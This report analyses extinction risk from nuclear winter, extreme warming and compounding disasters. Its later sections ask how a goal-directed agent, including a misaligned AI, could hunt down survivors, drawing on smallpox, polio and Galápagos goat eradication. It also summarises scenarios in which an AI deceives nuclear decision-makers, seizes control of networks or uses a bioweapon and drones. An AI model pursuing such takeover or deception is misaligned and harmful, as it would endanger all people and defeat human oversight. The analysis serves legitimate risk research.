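In the smallest nuclear war scenario, the world's main crops yield 7% fewer calories over the first five years, a larger drop than any since records began in 1961. In the largest, they yield about 90% less three to four years after the war, and temperatures over farmland fall by up to 14.8 °C. For comparison, the world was on average about 5 °C colder during the last ice age than it is today.

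The study's headline figures are more than 2 billion deaths from a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion from a war between the United States and Russia. The first figure comes from the two largest regional cases. Vision IAS's *Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) Yearbook 2026 Released* (2026) lists 190 warheads for India and 170 for Pakistan, a total of 360, which is fewer than the 500 used in the largest case. The other, the 37-million-tonne case, uses only 250, but each would have to be more powerful than anything either country has tested.

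The death tolls depend on how people respond as well as on the cold. Xia and colleagues assume that international trade in food stops and that people have eaten all stored food by the end of the first year. In the main estimates, half of the grain grown for livestock goes to people instead. Each country then feeds as many people as it can at 1,911 kilocalories a day, and everyone else gets nothing. Farmers do not switch to hardier crops, and nobody produces emergency foods such as seaweed or edible fungi. If countries instead shared all food equally, gave people all the livestock feed and eliminated household waste, everyone would have enough even in the 47-million-tonne case.

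Other assumptions make the estimates too low. The crop model leaves out killing frosts, ultraviolet damage, and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, all of which would probably reduce harvests further.

### How much soot would reach the stratosphere

The scenario of 100 Hiroshima-size bombs comes from *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (Robock et al., 2007), which found that such a war would cool the planet for years. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner et al., 2018), from Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the same war in more detail, starting with the fireballs and the spread of the fires. The fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below the 5 million in earlier work, but the vast majority stayed below about 12 kilometres, where rain removes it. None of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

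When Reisner and colleagues instead placed 5 million tonnes of soot in the upper part of the weather layer, their climate model gave results similar to the earlier ones. So the two groups largely agree about what soot does once it is high up. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) traces their disagreement to how they treat the source of the soot and the kind of fire.

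Robock objected that Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos had modelled a fire spreading through something like a suburb, whereas a bomb on a dense city would start a mass fire. He also said that the simulation ran for only 40 minutes and left out the heat that condensing water releases, which helps lift smoke. On the other hand, the Los Alamos team assumed that all the carbon in the burned fuel became soot, which they later said overstated the soot by a factor of 10 to 100.

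A study from Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, suggests that both groups could be right, but about different places. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020) combined a model of individual fire plumes with a global climate model. ZME Science reports that fires in dense urban areas would lower global temperatures by 1 to 1.5 °C, while suburban fires would have little or no effect. The only two cities attacked with nuclear weapons also burned differently, with a firestorm in Hiroshima but not in Nagasaki.

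Both sides cite forest fires as evidence. Smoke from fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 rose into the stratosphere as sunlight heated it, and stayed there for months, which supports the mechanism behind nuclear winter. But those fires sent up at most 0.02 million tonnes of soot, 1/250 of the amount from the smallest war in the table.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) is an independent review requested by the US Congress. The committee did no modelling and largely avoided saying which group was right, and its remit excluded fallout. It found the greatest uncertainty in the fires and their emissions, and in how people and economies would respond. It also noted that past studies had sometimes assumed a country would fire its whole arsenal, when about half is more likely. Its largest scenario uses 2,000 warheads, fewer than half of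 Xia's 4,400.

Ross (2025) observes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to predict severe cooling, while those at weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. He thinks institutional interests help explain the split, because a climate disaster that also harmed the attacker would undermine the case for striking first. Such interests are a reason to have outsiders check the laboratories' work, but they are not evidence about how high smoke rises, and the Livermore result does not fit the pattern neatly. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

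I think the Los Alamos work gives good reason to doubt that a small regional war would starve hundreds of millions of people. It is weaker evidence about a war between the United States and Russia, which would involve much larger weapons and thousands of burning districts. To assess the risk of extinction, it makes sense to assume the higher soot estimates are right and ask who would survive.

### Survivors of the worst case

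Of the 6.7 billion people in Xia's largest case, about 1.36 billion could still live on food produced in their own countries after two years. The United States, Russia and China lose about 99% of their food calories, while India loses about two-thirds. Australia and New Zealand do best. Once trade stops, wheat provides about half of Australia's calories, and in the model spring wheat grows there about as well as before, or better, because the country is warm enough that some cooling does little harm to the crop. Xia and colleagues expect both countries would receive many refugees.

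The sea would also provide food. It cools more slowly than land, and in the largest case the growth of the tiny plants that feed marine life falls by 37%, while crop production falls by around 90%. Wild sea fish supplied only about 0.5% of the world's calories in 2010, but half the catch would still contain enough calories for about 25 million people, if they had boats and could reach the fish.

The study's estimates stop at the end of the second year, but crop production is lowest in the third and fourth, so the eventual death toll could be higher than 5 billion. Even if the world's food supply fell by 99.9%, the remainder could feed about 10 million people at survival rations, which is 2,000 times the tournament's extinction threshold. Those people would need to live where the food was, as many fishing communities and subsistence farmers already do, including those on some of the islands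 that Boyd and Wilson ranked highest for surviving a loss of sunlight.

Luke Oman, who worked with Robock on the 2007 models, gave a rough estimate of the extinction risk in a 2012 interview with the researcher Carl Shulman. He put the chance that 150 million tonnes of soot would leave nobody alive at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, partly because humans with Stone Age technology survived the eruption of Toba, a supervolcano in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago. This is one scientist's judgement, but he had helped produce some of the most severe results in the field.

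Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), however, conclude in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* that severe ecological damage from a nuclear war could result in human extinction. Harvests would have to fail as completely in Australia, New Zealand and the tropics as in Russia, fisheries would have to collapse, and the darkness would have to outlast every community's food stores. More soot might not be enough to cause this, because the loss of sunlight may level off once the smoke is thick enough, according to the National Academies. Their committee also mentions that more snow and ice could reflect sunlight and prolong the cold into something like an ice age. People survived the last ice age, but they had far longer to adapt as it set in.

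### The limits of heat tolerance

Climate change works much more slowly. The world has warmed by about 1.4 °C since pre-industrial times, according to Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*. The UN Environment Programme projects 2.8 °C by 2100 under current policies, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). Warming would reach 2.6 °C if countries kept their present pledges, and about 2.1 °C if they also met their net-zero targets. Under current policies, temperatures could keep rising after 2100. Willis and colleagues put the chance of more than 4 °C of warming below 1%.

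People die of heat when their bodies cannot lose it as fast as they produce it. Even at rest, a person's body produces about 100 watts of heat, which it has to shed through the skin, mostly by sweating when the air is hot. Sweat cools the skin only if it evaporates, which it does slowly in humid air. Researchers use the *wet-bulb temperature*, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in a wet cloth, which depends on both heat and humidity. Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber argued in 2010 that nobody could survive a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C for more than several hours, even in the shade with plenty of water, because 35 °C is about the temperature of the skin.

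Daniel Vecellio and colleagues later found a lower limit. In their experiments, the core temperatures of healthy young adults doing light activity in humid heat began to rise without levelling off at a wet-bulb temperature of about 31 °C. In drier heat the limit was lower still. The table uses both limits.

| Global warming | Where heat passes a limit |
|---|---|
| 1.4 °C (now) | A few places near the Persian Gulf and in Pakistan have briefly reached 35 °C |
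| 2 °C | Parts of Pakistan, northern India, eastern China and sub-Saharan Africa pass the lower limit for many hours a year |
| 3 °C | So do parts of the eastern and central United States, South America and Australia |
| 7 °C | Some regions begin to pass 35 °C for long enough to be deadly |
| 11–12 °C | Such regions include the homes of most people, as they live today |

The rows for 2 °C and 3 °C come from a 2023 study by Vecellio, Huber and others, and the last two from Sherwood and Huber. Passing a limit for some hours a year would not empty a region, because people can stay indoors by day, cool a room or shelter underground if they have power or the right buildings. Heat also kills old and ill people well below either limit, and it stops farm work at levels well below those that kill farm workers. But even with the warming in the last row, the highlands and much of the far north and south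 would remain cool enough for people to live outdoors.

### How hot the planet could get

Warming of 11 °C or more is far beyond current projections for this century. It could come from burning a large share of all fossil fuels, or from a change in the climate system that amplified the warming. The most dramatic possibility is the loss of the low stratocumulus clouds that cover large areas of subtropical ocean and reflect sunlight back into space. These clouds last because their tops lose heat, which makes air sink and draws moisture up from the sea. More carbon dioxide weakens this cooling. In 2019 Tapio Schneider, Colleen Kaul and Kyle Pressel simulated the clouds in fine detail and found that they broke up once carbon dioxide passed about 1,200 parts per million, adding roughly 8 °C to global warming. The clouds did not return until carbon dioxide had fallen well below that level.

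A simple calculation gives the total. If warming is $S$ degrees for each doubling of carbon dioxide from the pre-industrial level of 280 parts per million, then at a concentration $C$ it is

$$\Delta T = S\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{C}{280}\right)$$

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives a likely range for $S$ of 2.5 to 4 °C. At 1,200 parts per million, that means 5 to 8 °C of warming, or 13 to 16 °C with the loss of clouds.

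The carbon dioxide concentration today is about 430 parts per million. If it kept rising by 3 parts per million a year, it would take more than 250 years to reach the threshold of 1,200. Schneider and colleagues simulated only a small patch of cloud and represented the rest of the atmosphere very simply, so the real threshold could be higher or lower. Their result is a good reason not to treat the usual range of warming as a maximum, but people would have a long time to stop the rise before reaching the threshold.

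The most extreme possibility is a *runaway greenhouse*, in which the oceans evaporate completely. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat and causes further warming. Normally this stops because a hotter planet also radiates more heat into space. But in a very hot, wet atmosphere, vapour blocks so much of this radiation that heat loss reaches a ceiling. Colin Goldblatt and colleagues calculated in 2013 that this ceiling is about 282 watts per square metre. Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, so it can still lose as much heat as it absorbs.

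Goldblatt and colleagues warned that the margin is smaller than scientists once thought, because an atmosphere full of vapour would absorb more sunlight, perhaps 294 watts per square metre in total. They concluded that greenhouse gases could in theory trigger a runaway, but that human emissions are probably not enough. Adding carbon dioxide does little to lower the ceiling, because water vapour already sets it. Deliberately releasing much stronger greenhouse gases would need a separate analysis.

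One troubling result concerns a milder case, the moist greenhouse, in which the oceans remain but the surface is far too hot for people. In 2016 Max Popp and colleagues modelled a planet covered entirely by ocean, and its average temperature rose above 57 °C when carbon dioxide reached 1,520 parts per million. The real Earth has probably had that much carbon dioxide before without becoming a moist greenhouse. About 50 million years ago, according to the IPCC, carbon dioxide was between 1,150 and 2,500 parts per million and the world was 10 to 18 °C warmer than in pre-industrial times. Mammals, including early primates, were widespread, though they had much longer to adapt than people would.

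### Whether researchers neglect the extremes

Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill both think climate change is very unlikely to kill everyone directly. In *The Precipice*, Ord argues that even with 20 °C of warming, many coasts and some high ground would have no days above the limit of heat and humidity that people can survive. MacAskill writes in *What We Owe the Future* that even 15 °C of warming would not push most regions past the temperatures that kill crops. I find Ord's claim about heat more convincing than MacAskill's about crops. Crops can fail below those temperatures if rainfall shifts or heat arrives during flowering, and few researchers have modelled farming in so hot a world.

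In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues call the possibility that climate change could cause global catastrophe or extinction "dangerously unexplored". They propose studying how climate change might cause mass death through famine, war, disease and extreme weather, and how failures might spread from one society to another. Florian Jehn, Kemp and others also found that IPCC reports pay too little attention to warming of 3 °C or more, given its likelihood.

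Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied that climate research already relies heavily on implausibly high emissions, so it does not lack extremes. Both complaints may be fair, because a study can assume very high emissions and still estimate only the effect on maize yields in one country, without considering whether states would collapse.

Much of the disagreement with Ord and MacAskill is about whether climate change could cause extinction directly. Kemp and colleagues do not show, or claim to show, that heat or hunger would kill the last survivors in Canada or Patagonia. They mainly worry that a damaged climate would combine with other dangers. The lack of studies is a reason to be uncertain about the combined risk, but it is not by itself a reason to think extinction is probable.

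### When a second disaster follows

Ord calls something a *risk factor* if it makes existential catastrophe more likely without necessarily causing it. He measures its contribution by comparing the total risk $X$ at the present level of the factor with the risk if the factor were as low as it could be:

$$F = P(X \mid f_{\text{now}}) - P(X \mid f_{\text{min}})$$

Climate change could be a large risk factor for human extinction even if heat alone never caused it. Kemp and colleagues describe one way this might happen. About 30 million people now live in places with an average annual temperature above 29 °C. With high emissions and high population growth, that number could reach about 2 billion by 2070. The affected regions would include seven laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens and parts of two nuclear-armed states. Hunger and migration there could make war or a laboratory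 accident more likely, though governments under such pressure would not inevitably start a war.

Nuclear war could lead to further disasters. It would destroy many of the laboratories and factories that make vaccines, and crowd hungry refugees into the countries that still had food. A state that was losing might release a biological weapon. War could also interrupt a programme of artificial cooling, as the pandemic does in Baum's double catastrophe.

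These combinations could kill far more people than either disaster alone. They do not automatically add up to extinction, because each disaster leaves a fraction of whoever is left. If a disaster kills 90% of people and others like it follow, the number alive after $k$ of them is

$$N_k = 8.2 \text{ billion} \times 0.1^{\,k}$$

It takes six such disasters in a row, with no recovery between them, to bring humanity down to 8,200 people.

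The formula assumes that every disaster is equally deadly to those who remain, but later disasters could be more or less deadly than that. People who survived a nuclear winter by fishing and growing their own food might be unusually likely to survive another disaster. But they might also live in only a few countries, which a single epidemic could reach. Without trade, a bad harvest that would once have caused only minor problems could starve a whole region.

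The risk of extinction also depends on whether the disasters strike the same places. Soot from a nuclear war would do the most damage to farming in Russia, Canada and northern Europe, which extreme heat would affect least. South Asia would keep more of its food production in a nuclear winter but would be among the first regions to become too hot. If the war came after severe warming, the cooling would start from a higher temperature, which might even help some harvests for a few years. People in New Zealand and Tasmania would have a fair chance of surviving both disasters, because these islands are mild, surrounded by sea and far from likely targets.

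The indirect route would end in extinction only if the later disaster were deadly in the places the earlier one had spared. Refugees could carry an engineered pandemic to New Zealand and the Pacific islands, for example, or mirror bacteria could infect both people and crops. Either disaster would have to arrive before survivors had recovered, and kill almost everyone in groups that had already survived a famine. The physical effects of soot and carbon dioxide do not make such a sequence likely, but a society fighting over food would struggle to prevent it.

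## How a goal-directed agent differs from a catastrophe without aims

After a first disaster, an agent trying to kill everyone could find out where the survivors were and choose its next action accordingly. It would not have to wait for a second disaster to strike the places the first had spared.

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, write the probability that a risk ends in extinction as

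$$p = c\,g\,e$$

where $c$ is the probability that it causes a catastrophe at all, $g$ is the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and $e$ is the probability that a global catastrophe goes on to end the species. They then ask how a cause of death could get to every last person. It could be present wherever people can live, like a toxin spread through the whole atmosphere. People could carry it with them, as they carry infections. Or somebody could deliberately try to reach everyone. Otherwise, they write, humanity would have to be "extraordinarily unlucky" for the catastrophe to reach everyone by chance. A catastrophe could also end the species indirectly, for example by ruining the environment, as in a nuclear winter.

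Of the five worked examples, only hostile AI deliberately pursues the last survivors. A pandemic started by terrorists is grouped with the infections because the pathogen, once loose, spreads without anyone directing it. Deliberate pursuit mainly raises $e$, since an agent that wants no survivors can anticipate and respond to survivors' plans.

### Four properties

An agent trying to cause extinction could differ from an aimless catastrophe in four ways:

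- *Aim.* Survivors count as failure, so there is a reason to continue after 99.99% of people are dead.
- *Observation.* The agent can learn who is still alive, and where.
- *Adaptation.* If a method leaves people alive, the agent can switch to one that works on those people.
- *Persistence.* The agent can go on acting after society has collapsed.

In the formula for counting survivors, let the size $n_i$, reach $r_i$ and lethality $\ell_i$ of each group change over time. The group's size after each step is then

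$$n_i(t+1) = n_i(t)\,\bigl(1 - r_i(t)\,\ell_i(t)\bigr)$$

In an aimless catastrophe, $r_i$ and $\ell_i$ may rise or fall, but group $i$'s survival does not cause them to rise. If an agent has an aim and can observe and adapt, the group's survival gives it a reason to raise them. If the agent is also persistent, they do not drop to zero when factories, governments and power grids stop working.

| Cause | Aim | Observation | Adaptation | Persistence |
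|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | None | None | Evolution favours strains that spread | Usually fades as it runs out of susceptible people |
| Nuclear war | To defeat an enemy | While commanders can see their targets | While commanders can give orders | Soot stays up for years but thins out |
| Climate change | None | None | None | Centuries, with or without people |
| Human attacker | Possible but very rare | Good, but usually local | Good | Poor, because attackers need food, helpers and safety |
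| Misaligned AI | Possible, not certain | Potentially worldwide | Potentially very good | Only if machines can keep running without people |

Climate change would outlast any society, so persistence alone does not distinguish a goal-directed agent from a catastrophe without aims. But carbon dioxide would not heat Patagonia more if people took shelter there. Viruses evolve, but selection acts only on those already infecting somebody, so it cannot favour a strain for its ability to reach an island where nobody has the disease.

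A misaligned AI could be good at observing and adapting without aiming to kill everyone. For example, it might want more computing power and not care whether villagers in New Guinea lived or died.

### The argument against relying on isolation

The case for thinking that an agent could reach survivors whom other catastrophes miss has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Catastrophes without aims spare people for reasons such as distance, lack of contact and stored food.
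2. An agent that wants to kill everyone can learn those reasons and act on them.
3. The agent stays able to act while society collapses.
4. Isolation therefore protects people less against such an agent than against a catastrophe without aims.

There is good evidence that aimless catastrophes spare people for these reasons. *No Place to Hide*, a review of where people would best withstand seven kinds of global catastrophe, including nuclear war, volcanic eruptions and pandemics, found that geographic isolation and self-sufficiency in food were among the most common sources of resilience, but that no place was resilient against all seven. Some aimless causes might not spare even remote people. If mirror bacteria contaminated soil everywhere, or harvests failed everywhere for long enough, few people would survive even without an agent hunting for them.

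The most common objection to the claim about agents is that remote people are hard to reach and pose no threat. Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament repeatedly made this point in rationales that Hadshar collected. One team cited two million people in the Sahara and about ten thousand in uncontacted tribes. Another argued that an AI at war with humanity would fight only the people who could resist it, and would have no more reason to hunt down villagers in Papua New Guinea than to exterminate the world's raccoons. A third team thought that tracking down nearly everybody would take so many resources that an AI would have to be "explicitly focused on causing human extinction".

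An AI that kills people because they are in its way can stop once the rest are harmless, which is a strong objection to the idea that any hostile AI would kill everyone. The objection doesn't apply to an AI that aims to kill everyone, and such an AI could still use its knowledge of where people were. The forecasters' point about the resources needed for a search applies to this AI too, although other participants replied that an advanced AI could develop technologies nobody has yet thought of, which might reduce the resources it needed.

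An agent could also kill remote people without looking for them. Some forecasters imagined an AI that removed oxygen from the air to stop metal from corroding, or cooled the planet because computers run better in the cold. Either change would reach islands as well as cities. This would be *side-effect extinction*, in which an agent pursues something else and destroys what humans need to live. Whether an AI in control would do this depends on its motives. The raccoon argument does not settle the question, because people have often destroyed the habitat of animals that posed no threat to them.

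An agent seeking extinction is also at a disadvantage because it has to defeat the strongest group of people, while most attackers can gain by striking the weakest target. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) compared ways to spend a limited budget on protecting several sites. It found that the defender should spend where the money has the greatest effect if the threat is chance events, but should strengthen the most vulnerable sites if the threat is a strategist. But striking the weakest group does little to cause extinction, because humanity survives if even one viable group does.

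An agent can make separate groups' chances of survival depend on each other. In the estimate for 800 groups, Rodriguez assumed that they would fail independently. But an agent that learned to find one kind of shelter could look for every other shelter of that kind. A hundred identical bunkers might then be little safer than one, while a bunker, a fishing island and a band of desert herders would each pose a different problem for the agent.

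The easiest premise to doubt is that the agent stays able to act. Human attackers live in the society they are attacking, and an AI may depend on it too. *Extinction Attacks*, an essay that considers such an attack from an AI's perspective, estimates that an AI that could not replace its own hardware would last only a few years after the people who maintained it were gone. It would therefore need either a workforce of machines or some people willing to work for it. If a first attack killed far fewer people than planned and the survivors knew the AI was responsible, they could shut it down before it tried again. Preparing for longer would make failure less likely but discovery more likely.

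Even if all the premises are true, they imply only that isolation protects people less. The agent still has to cross the distance, and people who are hard to find may survive several attempts. How much isolation helps depends on how many attempts the agent makes and whether it gets better at them.

### What repeated attempts can do

Suppose a cause of death strikes in rounds, and in each round a share $s_i$ of group $i$ survives. The number of people alive after $k$ rounds is

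$$N_k = \sum_i n_i\,s_i^{\,k}$$

If a random 1% of people survive each round, the population falls from 8.2 billion to 82 million, then to 820,000, 8,200 and 82. The fourth round takes it below the tournament's threshold of 5,000. In this model, almost any catastrophe that kept recurring would soon cause extinction, whether or not anyone directed it.

The result depends on assuming that everyone is equally likely to survive. Suppose instead that 100,000 people are much harder to kill because of where or how they live, and that 90% of them survive each round, while everyone else still has a 1% chance of surviving.

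| After round | Other people | Hard-to-reach people | Share of everybody alive who survived that round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81,999,000 | 90,000 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 819,990 | 81,000 | 1.1% |
| 3 | 8,200 | 72,900 | 9% |
| 4 | 82 | 65,610 | 81% |
| 29 | 0 | 4,710 | 90% |

The population now takes 29 rounds, instead of four, to fall below 5,000. The hard-to-reach group is about one person in 82,000 at the start, so it barely affects the death toll in the first round. By the fourth round it contains nearly everyone who is left. The cause is as strong as before, but it has already killed most of the people it kills easily. If 99% of the hard-to-reach group survived each round, it would take 299 rounds. If 5,000 people were completely safe from this cause, the population would never fall below that number.

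An agent could change this by changing its methods. Suppose that after four rounds it recognises what the remaining people have in common and finds a method that kills half of them each round. The population then falls below 5,000 after four more rounds, whereas an agent that kept repeating its original method would need 25 more. An agent that persisted without learning would therefore be much less dangerous than one that quickly adapted to the hardest cases.

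The time between attacks also matters because births can replace the people lost. A group that loses 10% of its members has to grow by about 11% to recover, which takes a little over five years at 2% a year. If such losses came further apart than that, the group would not shrink in the long run. Natural disasters big enough to kill most of humanity happen far less often than every five years, whereas an agent could try again within weeks.

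The model leaves out how survivors might adapt. After each attack, they could raise $s_i$ over time by moving, hiding better, learning what had killed the others or fighting back. Goats and viruses also change under pressure, and people's attempts to eliminate them show what happens when both sides adapt.

### Smallpox, rinderpest and the goats of the Galápagos

Smallpox is the only human disease that people have deliberately eradicated. The World Health Organization first advised countries to vaccinate at least 80% of their people, and later 100% (Cohen, 2019, *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*). Even very high coverage left gaps in which the virus could spread. In Central Java, vaccinators had reached over 95% of the population, yet more than 1,700 people caught the disease, nearly all of them people the vaccinators had missed. The programme then switched to looking for cases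 and concentrating vaccination around them.

*Smallpox Eradication* reports that more than 150,000 field workers were searching India for the disease at one time, and that they found thousands of unrecorded outbreaks in villages. The last outbreak was among nomads in the Ogaden desert, who carried it from Ethiopia into Somalia while the two countries were fighting over the region. Workers found more than 3,000 cases before they contained it, and the last natural infection occurred in October 1977. The final carriers were thus the people a campaign would have most trouble reaching, because they moved around in a remote war zone. The virus still exists in two laboratories because people chose to keep it.

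Rinderpest, a cattle disease, followed a similar course. Annual mass vaccination cleared it from most countries but failed in several, including Ethiopia, Uganda and Sudan, where herders moved with their cattle and governments had little money. According to *A Novel Integrated and Labile eHealth System for Monitoring Dog Rabies Vaccination*, those countries eradicated it within a few years after switching to vaccinating in communities they knew were infected.

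Removing the last members of a population is slow and expensive, and goats are the clearest example. People had brought goats to the Galápagos Islands, where they ate the plants that native animals depended on. *Archipelago-Wide Island Restoration in the Galápagos Islands* (Carrion, Donlan and colleagues, 2011) reports that hunters removed 79,579 goats from the island of Santiago over four and a half years, for $6.1 million. The last 1,000 goats, about 1% of the total, took a year and a half and cost $2 million, a third of both the time and the money. Most of the goats cost between $10 and $100 each to remove, but the final ones cost more than $10,000 each.

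On Isabela, a larger island, the hunters used what they had learned. They shot 55,657 goats from helicopters. When few were left, they fitted radio collars to over 700 goats and released them. Goats are sociable, so these "Judas goats" went looking for the remaining herds and led the hunters to them. The teams checked on the collared animals 5,470 times and killed 3,439 wild goats they found with them. The work cost $65 per goat and $9 per hectare, compared with $81 per goat and $110 per hectare on Santiago.

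The goats' need for company had presumably helped them survive, but the hunters used it against them. Human survivors would have similar needs, and the fires and radios that could bring scattered bands together would also help anyone searching for them.

Some of the success on the islands was temporary. Carrion and colleagues recorded at least nine cases where people put goats back on islands that hunters had cleared, sometimes to protest over fishing permits. In 2011 goats remained on three islands, all inhabited.

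These campaigns support the claim that agents can reach survivors whom a blanket method misses. They are weaker evidence about how easily an agent could do the same to people. Villagers who wanted to be rid of smallpox often helped the vaccinators, and the goats could not fight back or work out why helicopters kept coming to the collared animals. Both campaigns also relied on functioning states, markets and supply lines. An agent hunting people would have far more land to search, since the world's land area is more than 30,000 times that of Isabela.

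### Campaigns that stopped short

In *Towards the endgame and beyond*, Klepac, Metcalf and colleagues (2013) use "endgame" for the stage of a disease elimination campaign when few cases remain and the effort is too intense to keep up indefinitely. Several earlier campaigns never reached this stage or could not complete it, and each lacked something that an agent trying to cause human extinction would need.

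| Disease | What went wrong | What the campaign lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Hookworm | Mass treatment reduced infections without curing them | A fully effective method |
| Yellow fever | Monkeys also carried the virus | Reach |
| Yaws | Treatment with penicillin stopped too early | Persistence |
| Malaria | Parasites and mosquitoes became resistant, and the plan was too rigid for local conditions | Adaptation |

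Polio shows how long the last stage of eradication can take. The eradication campaign began in 1988, when the world had more than 350,000 cases of paralysis a year. By 2023 there were only 12 cases of wild polio, but Pakistan and Afghanistan have never interrupted the spread of the virus (Mbaeyi, Kishore and colleagues, 2026, *Eradicating polio in Pakistan and other countries in the Eastern Mediterranean region*). *Progress toward poliomyelitis eradication* reports that cases rose to 99 in 2024 and that the campaign has moved its target date to 2029. The figures for the two countries in *To end polio, we must reach children still being missed* (Memish and Ahmed, 2026) add up to 52 cases in 2025 and 49 so far in 2026.

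The polio eradication campaign knows roughly where the virus is and has an effective vaccine, but it still cannot reach every child. *Impediments to Progress Toward Polio Eradication During 2014–2024* attributes this to a lack of access to areas where armed conflict makes vaccination dangerous, and to poor work in safe areas. In 2025 a funding crisis forced the programme to lay off field staff. An agent can therefore have a clear aim, good information and decades of experience, and still fail because its workers are careless, its money runs out or armed people keep it away.

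### A species that nobody set out to destroy

The passenger pigeon was perhaps the most abundant bird on Earth in the nineteenth century, numbering about four billion, but the last one died in 1914. *Novel evolutionary dynamics of small populations in breast cancer*, a paper on cancer treatment that uses the bird as an analogy, attributes the initial decline to mass hunting and the clearing of hardwood forests. The pigeons relied on huge flocks to avoid predators, find food and choose breeding sites, and the last birds died out because small flocks could not do these things well enough, rather than directly from hunting or forest clearing.

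Hunters drove the passenger pigeon extinct while pursuing meat and money. They could observe the flocks and change their methods, so they had most of an agent's properties, but extinction was not their aim. This is a good reason to take seriously the possibility of extinction as a side effect of pursuing other goals.

But people may not share the passenger pigeon's vulnerability in small numbers. Humans have lived in small bands for most of their history, and a few hundred survivors with land and seeds would have a much better chance than a few hundred pigeons. An agent that killed 99.99% of humanity in pursuit of something else would still leave 820,000 people, unless it also destroyed their surroundings, as people destroyed the pigeon's forests.

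### People who wanted to kill everyone

*Extinction of the human species* counts Aum Shinrikyo among groups with a near-apocalyptic ideology, whether or not the cult wanted to kill everybody. In the 1990s it had thousands of members, trained scientists and a lot of money. Its biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone, while its chemical attacks, including the one on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killed about twenty people.

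Aum adapted by turning to chemicals after its biological attempts failed, but it could not persist, because police raided its buildings two days after the subway attack and arrested its leader within two months. Working in secret had also made it harder to test its weapons or ask outsiders for help.

A human group that aimed to cause extinction would also struggle to recruit. It would need skilled people who were willing to die and let their families die, and any new member could go to the police. A group small enough to keep the secret may be too small to carry out the plan. The Gaia Liberation Front, a tiny radical environmentalist group, called for human extinction in the 1990s and is not known to have attacked anyone. An AI that could run many copies of itself would have less trouble finding helpers that shared its aim, although human operators might still notice what the copies were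 doing.

Genocides show what people can do when they single out a group and know where its members live, though they are not attempts to end the species. In Rwanda in 1994, the killers used roadblocks, identity cards and neighbours' knowledge to find Tutsi. By most estimates they killed well over half of the country's Tutsi in about a hundred days, a larger share than the 1918 influenza killed almost anywhere. The genocide ended when a rebel army defeated the government that had organised it. Survivors had hidden, fled across borders or lived in areas the rebels already held. If an attacker operated worldwide, there might be no safe border to cross and no outside army to stop it.

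In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, an AI attacks humanity with a biological weapon. *Extinction Attacks* quotes its account, in which the weapon kills "almost everyone" and the survivors are "mopped up by drones". A very severe pandemic might do the same as the weapon without any direction, but the drones also find people whom isolation or shelter had protected, including some in bunkers and submarines. By then the AI already controls a large robot economy, so it can carry on without human workers.

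*Extinction Attacks* contrasts this with a story by Josh Clymer in which an AI wins by using a biological weapon that leaves 3% of humanity, about 246 million people, alive but powerless. Neither story is evidence about what would happen. *AI 2027* also covers the hunt for survivors in only a few words, although the polio campaign has spent more than twenty years on its last 1% of cases.

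## Whether an AI could kill everyone by known means

In May 2025 Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examines whether an attack like the one in *AI 2027* could work. They hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for a counterexample. They assessed how much worse an AI could make three dangers that people already fear (nuclear war, disease and climate change).

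Vermeer wrote in Scientific American that the team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, and not whether it would try. This meant they didn't have to guess the motives of machines that don't exist yet. They also doubted that forecasts of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, which often fall between 0 and 10%, were much use to policymakers.

One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but failing to find one would not rule out the danger, because an AI might do something the team never considered.

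### Nuclear weapons

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), a news article that quotes the RAND report at length, lists three ways AI might cause nuclear war. A government could deliberately give AI a role in launch decisions. An AI could deceive the people who make those decisions with political messages about an adversary or false technical data. Or it could gain control without permission through computer networks when safeguards had weakened.

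The team took these routes seriously as causes of nuclear war but found no plausible way for any of them to cause extinction. Vermeer explains that this holds even if an AI could launch every warhead in the world. People are too numerous and dispersed for the explosions to hit them all, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland. Even if the AI aimed at the places with the most fuel to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, which some mammals and birds survived.

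A rough calculation supports the point about dispersal. If each of the world's 12,187 warheads flattened 50 square kilometres, together they would flatten about 609,000 square kilometres, which is somewhat larger than France but only 0.4% of the world's land.

This conclusion depends on the size of today's arsenals. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that if AI made the world's industry many times larger, nuclear arsenals could grow by a similar factor. With a hundred times as many warheads, the flattened area in the calculation above would be 41% of the world's land, and the RAND analysis would need redoing. But an arsenal of more than a million warheads would take years to build, and other states would probably notice.

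### Pathogens

The team judged that biological design could probably make a pathogen nearly 100% lethal, and that AI could help an attack reach the whole world quickly. They could not conclude that such an attack would kill everyone, because some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening. The AI would have to take further action to find and kill the people in those communities.

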